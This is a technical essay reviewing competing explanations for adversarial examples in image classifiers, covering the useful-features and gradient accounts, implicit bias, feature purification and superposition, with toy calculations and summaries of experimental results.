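Nakkiran's non-transferring examples show that useful features cannot explain every adversarial example, but ordinary attacks at the usual perturbation budget seldom produce such examples. On balance, this evidence suggests that adversarial examples for image classifiers arise more from useful features than from bugs.

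That conclusion contrasts features with bugs, but the gradient account differs from the bug view. A direction can be both steep and informative, as the weak inputs are. The relabelled-image experiment shows that many of the directions an attacker uses are informative, but not whether adversarial training works by flattening the network along them. Two later results also complicate the comparison. In 2024, a gradient penalty on clean images came close to matching adversarial training on ImageNet, and in 2026, Crawford and colleagues classed 64% of successful attacks as bugs at the very small budget of 1/255.

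### Where the predictions differ

With unlimited data, the loss determines every weight of a linear classifier, so the classifier can be steep only where steepness helps it predict the label. A deep network trained on a finite set of images can be steep for other reasons, such as its random starting weights or a few wrong labels it has memorised. The two accounts make different predictions when an experiment changes either the information in the data or these other causes, but not both.

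| Experiment | If fragile features are the cause | If steepness alone is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on adversarial changes whose labels contradict the visible object | The network learns the true classes | No reason to expect this | 43.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 10% |
| Enlarge images by copying pixels, which adds no information | ℓ∞ robustness stays the same | Ordinary networks become easier to attack | They became easier to attack |
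| Train on data with no fragile pattern but some wrong labels | The network is robust | The network is vulnerable once it fits the wrong labels | A change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it |
| Attack a network with random weights | No useful features to exploit | Small changes flip the answer | Small changes flip the answer |
| Rebuild the training images from a robust network's features, then train in the ordinary way | The new network is robust | The new network is still easy to attack | Robust accuracy of 21.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but 2.0% at 8/255 in ℓ∞ |

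Neither account is right about every result in the table. The first result can be explained only by informative directions. The next three show vulnerability that useful features cannot explain, although two of them come from artificial data or untrained networks and may reveal little about ordinary classifiers. The last result is ambiguous because the rebuilt images may still contain fragile patterns.

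All five experiments concern why networks are vulnerable. To learn why adversarial training helps, researchers could repeat the fixed-target experiment but change the images using a network trained with a gradient penalty. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network for this, the new network trained on the changed images relied on the visible object and scored only 5.8% on the true labels. A similar score with the penalised network would suggest that the gradient penalty alone had made that network drop the same fragile patterns, without being trained on attacked images. A score well above 10% would mean that the penalised network still relied on those patterns, though its output changed less steeply in response to them, and that adversarial training removes something the penalty leaves in place.

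## Why do networks learn directions that are so easy to attack?

Neither account explains why training so often produces a network that is easy to attack. A network need not use a fragile pattern just because the data contains it, and less steep functions usually fit the training images too. Some theorists attribute the problem to gradient descent, which tends to reach certain solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Others attribute it to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

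### Small weights and a steep function

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study a problem for which a robust network is known to exist. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with each cluster labelled +1 or −1. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly orthogonal, so any two are far apart. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained by gradient descent with extremely small steps.

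Many different networks fit such data. Earlier theorems establish that once the training loss is low enough, the weights $\theta$ converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example.}$$

Among the networks that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1, gradient descent favours those with small weights, though not necessarily the smallest. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every network that gradient descent can converge to in this way classifies new data well but changes its answer after a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. Another network with the same architecture withstands perturbations whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The harmful perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so the same one works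 across inputs and networks.

A simplified case shows why small weights can be a bad sign. The data has 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, 50 with each label. The cluster centres are exactly at right angles to each other, and there is almost no noise. One solution has only two hidden units, one that adds up the input's components along all the positive centres and one that does the same for the negative centres. Another has a unit for each cluster, with a threshold that keeps the unit off unless the input's component along that centre is at least half the centre's length. Both solutions give every centre a margin of 1.

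| | Two shared units | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squared weights | 0.14 | 100 |
| ℓ2 length of the input gradient at a centre | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change that flips the answer | 10 | 71 |

An attacker can fool the shared units by subtracting 1% of every positive centre and adding 1% of every negative one, or the reverse. Each change is tiny, but the units add up all 100. The other network's thresholds block these small contributions.

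The theorem concerns ordinary training. In the example, adversarial training with a budget of 20 would rule out the network with shared units, because the attack would make it misclassify every training point. The network with separate units would still classify them all correctly under attack, but this does not prove that gradient descent would find it.

This answer fits both accounts. The attacker's direction predicts the label perfectly, so it is a useful feature, and it is non-robust at any budget above 10. The fragile network is also steeper, so a penalty on the input gradient would favour the robust network in this example. Penalising the weights would instead favour the fragile one.

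### Feature purification

In the example with clusters, the robust and fragile networks look completely different inside. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, describe a case where they are almost the same. Each image is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \xi.$$

The patterns $M_j$ are orthogonal and have length 1, and $\xi$ is the noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ strengths $z_j$ are non-zero in any image. The label is the sign of $\sum_j s_j z_j$, where the numbers $s_j$ are all of similar size, so every pattern contributes a little to the label. The network has one hidden layer, whose units output zero for signals below a threshold.

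Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. Many hidden units learn to detect a single pattern, but not quite cleanly. Ignoring constant factors, the weights of a unit that detects pattern $j$ are

$$w \approx s_j M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{i\ne j} s_i M_i.$$

The sum on the right, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other pattern. It builds up because each gradient step moves the weights in directions that correlate with the label on average, and every pattern correlates slightly with the label. Most of the patterns are absent from an ordinary image, so the mixture has almost no effect there and ordinary training does not remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the mixtures appear even when training starts from units that each detect one pure pattern.

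For example, suppose there are a million patterns and each image contains 400 of them, with strengths of +0.05 or −0.05, so that the image has length 1. Let every $s_j$ be +1 or −1, and let the network have one unit per pattern with a threshold of 0.025. The mixture typically changes a unit's signal by 0.0004 on an ordinary image. An attacker who shifts all million patterns slightly against the label, using a change of total length 0.01, moves a unit's signal by 0.004. This is less than a tenth of the unit's normal signal of 0.05, but all 400 active units shift in the same direction, so the output moves by 1.6. The output on an ordinary image is typically about 0.7. Without the mixtures, a change of that length could move the output by at most about 0.2.

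Adversarial training removes the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarially training an ordinarily trained network with a one-step gradient attack gives it almost perfect accuracy against every ℓ2 perturbation within the budget, including those the training attack would not find. The total squared change to the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. On this view, adversarial training cleans up a small part of each feature the network already has, rather than teaching it new robust features or deleting whole non-robust ones.

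Their experiments on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and ResNet-34 fit this description. The hidden weights before and after adversarial training were strongly correlated, though both differed greatly from the random starting weights. The ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy before adversarial training, and over 65% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy afterwards. Correlation is a rough measure, though, because a small difference in weights can greatly change a deep network's output.

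The change has to happen in the hidden units. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that on the same data, a fixed neural tangent kernel, which cannot change its features, gets about half of the inputs wrong under much smaller attacks, however it is trained. Their proof about adversarial training is also artificial in places, because they raise the thresholds by hand during training and keep the output weights fixed.

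Under feature purification, the mixture direction predicts the label to some degree and is the same for every network trained on the data, which fits the features account. But the network barely uses this direction on clean images, so "relying on a non-robust feature" describes the problem poorly. Adversarial training helps by removing sensitivity that the network did not need for classification, as in the gradient account.

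### Strong patterns in few places, weak ones in many

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give more weight to the features account. They divide each image into patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern that identifies the class, such as a cat's ear, and the rest contain a weak pattern that also identifies it, such as a faint texture. The attacker is allowed to change the image enough to erase the weak pattern but not the strong one.

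The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the results. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU, which responds to a weak signal in proportion to the signal's cube. Let $A$ be how strongly a filter has learned the strong pattern and $B$ how strongly it has learned the weak one. Early in ordinary training they grow at rates proportional to

$$A^2\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{strong}}\alpha_p^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{weak}}\beta_p^3,$$

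where $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the strengths of the patterns in patch $p$. Li and Li's simulation has one patch of strength 2 and 15 patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The weak pattern grows faster because it appears in so many places. The squares then widen the gap. If $A$ and $B$ both start at 0.01 and follow these rates, $A$ has only doubled by the time $B$ has grown a hundredfold. By then the network classifies the training images well, the loss is small, and learning slows before the network has learned much of the strong pattern.

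Li and Li prove that ordinary training produces a network with almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. An attacker can fool the network by replacing the weak pattern in each patch with the weak pattern of another class. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Adversarial training starts the same way, because the attack is ineffective until the network has learned something to attack. Once $B$ is large enough, the attack erases the weak pattern and $B$ stops growing. The simulation's attack budget of 1.2 leaves the strong pattern with a strength of at least 0.8, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually overtakes $B$. In the simulation, the network reached perfect clean accuracy while its robust accuracy was still zero, and robust accuracy began to rise only after about 150 passes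 through the data.

The theorem's guarantee that the final network withstands every perturbation within the budget looks doubtful, because the attack in the analysis only weakens evidence for the correct class. If the attacker instead added the strong pattern of a wrong class, at strength 1.2, to all 16 patches, a network that uses only strong patterns and responds linearly would have 19.2 units of evidence for the wrong class and at most 2 for the right one. The analysis is more convincing as an explanation of which patterns grow than as a proof of robustness.

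Li and Li also tracked training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt test images from the representations of ordinary and robust networks and measured accuracy on each set. Ordinary training mainly improved accuracy on images rebuilt from the ordinary network, while adversarial training limited that improvement and raised accuracy on images rebuilt from the robust network. However, the attempts to train on robustified images suggested that rebuilt images may not separate the two kinds of feature cleanly.

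This answer supports the features account by explaining why a network would learn fragile patterns instead of robust ones that predict the class just as well. But the model's data contain fragile patterns by assumption, so the model can't be evidence that photographs contain them.

### How overlapping directions help an attacker

In all three theories, the vulnerable direction is a sum of many small contributions that correlate with the label. Superposition can make a network vulnerable through patterns unrelated to the label.

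Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles. It can still represent 100 features if their directions overlap and only a few features are present at a time. The network reads the strength of feature $j$ by projecting the layer's activations onto its direction $v_j$. If every direction has length 1 and feature $i$ has strength $a_i$, the reading is

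$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose "wheel" overlaps by 0.2 with each of the 99 other directions. If three other features are present at strength 0.5, they raise the reading for "wheel" by 0.3, which the network can cancel with a threshold of 0.3. But an attacker can raise all 99 other features by 0.05 each. This change has a total length of about 0.5 and raises the reading by $99 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.99$. After subtracting the threshold, the network still detects a wheel at a strength of about 0.7, though the attacker added none. Raising "wheel" itself by 0.5 would have raised the reading only about half as much.

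The overlap makes the reading steeper. If $k$ directions of length 1 spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all of them, including itself, add up to $k/n$. The reading's gradient with respect to the feature strengths therefore has length $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions this is about 2.2, compared with 1 when the directions do not overlap. Superposition may therefore cause the steepness that the gradient account describes.

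In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the patterns are all orthogonal, so the traces of other patterns in each unit come from gradient descent rather than from having too few dimensions.

### The first toy models

Elhage and colleagues connected superposition with adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list:

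$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

They varied the sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. With sparser features, the network packed more of them into each dimension and became easier to attack. They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, calculated as the sum of the squared weights in $W$ divided by the number of hidden dimensions. The sum roughly counts the features the network represents, because each of those has a direction of length about 1, while a feature it ignores has a length near 0.

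Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that this experiment shows superposition is the cause. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, and a network that represents more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to use. The starting scale of the weights could also matter, since software commonly adjusts it to the width of a layer, and it was unclear how the toy networks were initialised.

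Another objection is that the number of "features per dimension" depends on the scale of the weights. In an ordinary ReLU network without thresholds, doubling a layer's weights quadruples this number but doesn't change any predicted class. Defenders of the experiment reply that the toy network uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct its input, so doubling them would spoil the reconstruction. They are right that the scale of the weights matters in the toy network, but both sides agree that the measure doesn't carry over to other models.

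The most serious objection comes from real networks. If narrow layers force features to overlap more, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. Defenders answer that a deep, narrow network need not have more superposition, because it may have as many units in total for the same features. Sceptics reply that a narrow layer must still hold more information per unit if it carries the same information about the image. Neither side can settle the point without a way to measure superposition in both kinds of network.

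### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis repeated the toy experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025), using 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 networks at different sparsities and attacked each with changes 10% as long as the average input. With the 2022 style of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. A gradient attack gave the same general trend, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

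Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training the toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared closely, features overlapped twice as much on average in the non-robust network. This comparison avoids the problem of changing the data, although adversarial training may alter more than superposition. Robust networks were also often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the amount of overlap can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

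They also compared real networks, ImageNet ResNet-18s trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such networks directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a long learned list. With the same number of features allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But a robust network's activations might vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlapped.

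Attacks also switched on more of these learned features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features was 126 for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. Interference would produce the increase under PGD, but so would an attack that added many real patterns to an image.

Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in the ResNet-18. Outside the toy models, they have evidence that robust training changes a proxy for superposition, but no evidence that superposition makes a network vulnerable.

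### Attacks on a narrow layer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled superposition by setting the width of a layer. In their artificial task, the input lists evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with only $m$ dimensions. Because the correct answer can always be computed, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

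When $m$ equalled $k$, the class directions were at right angles to each other and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With narrower layers, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell steeply.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

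Each step to the right in the table also adds classes, which could make the task harder. But the number of classes alone can't explain the results, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%. This comparison is therefore better evidence for superposition as a cause than the 2022 experiment.

The experiment may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together, then trained pairs of networks from different starting weights. When the evidence was independent, each network arranged its class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for particular pairs of classes appeared together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly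 the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In this model, the data determine whether networks share a weakness, even though the attack works through features unrelated to the target class.

They also report that PGD's changes closely matched the best attack calculated from the class directions, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the calculated attack is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients.

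Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. A strong correlation is not surprising with two dimensions, because two numbers then determine all ten scores. In a transformer without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when they increased weight decay, which made the activations vary in fewer dimensions.

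These image experiments measure the structure of attacks, not how often they succeed. They do not show that reducing superposition would make an image classifier more robust. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

The superposition experiments support the gradient account's claim that an attacked direction need not carry information about the target class, and superposition may explain some of the steepness. The fixed-target result is harder to explain this way. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain overlapping combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. The wheel example gives this idea some support, because the most efficient attack would raise "wheel" itself about five times as much as any other single feature. But "wheel" would make up only a fifth of the squared length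 of the change, and nobody appears to have tested whether a new network could learn enough from it.

### Does adversarial training drop the fragile features?

If adversarial training makes a network stop representing non-robust features, the network has fewer features to pack into the same space. Elimadi (2026) proposed this link between non-robust features and superposition in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same toy network with 20 dimensions and 100 features, 30 labelled robust and 70 non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsities tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsities.

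The exact match is not very informative, because the set-up nearly guarantees it. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, so the two groups differ only in size. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 depending on sparsity. No non-robust feature exceeds 0.2, and an attacker could typically erase all of those present in an input with about half the budget. Keeping the non-robust features also does little to reduce the network's loss. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, so ignoring a robust feature adds $(6.0/0.2)^2 = 900$ times as much to it as ignoring a non-robust one.

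Non-robust features are interesting because they are faint patterns that help with classification. The network here also predicts no label and only reconstructs its input, so its small features don't have this property.

A more informative experiment avoided this built-in difference by giving all 100 features the same range. Adversarial training still made the network drop more of them than ordinary training did. Elimadi chose the four sparsities because the effect was consistent there, so it may not hold at others. The result supports the claim that robust networks represent fewer features, which is compatible with both accounts, but it isn't evidence that the missing features are the non-robust ones Ilyas and colleagues describe. A fairer test would train a classifier on data where the fragile features predict the label as well as the robust ones do.
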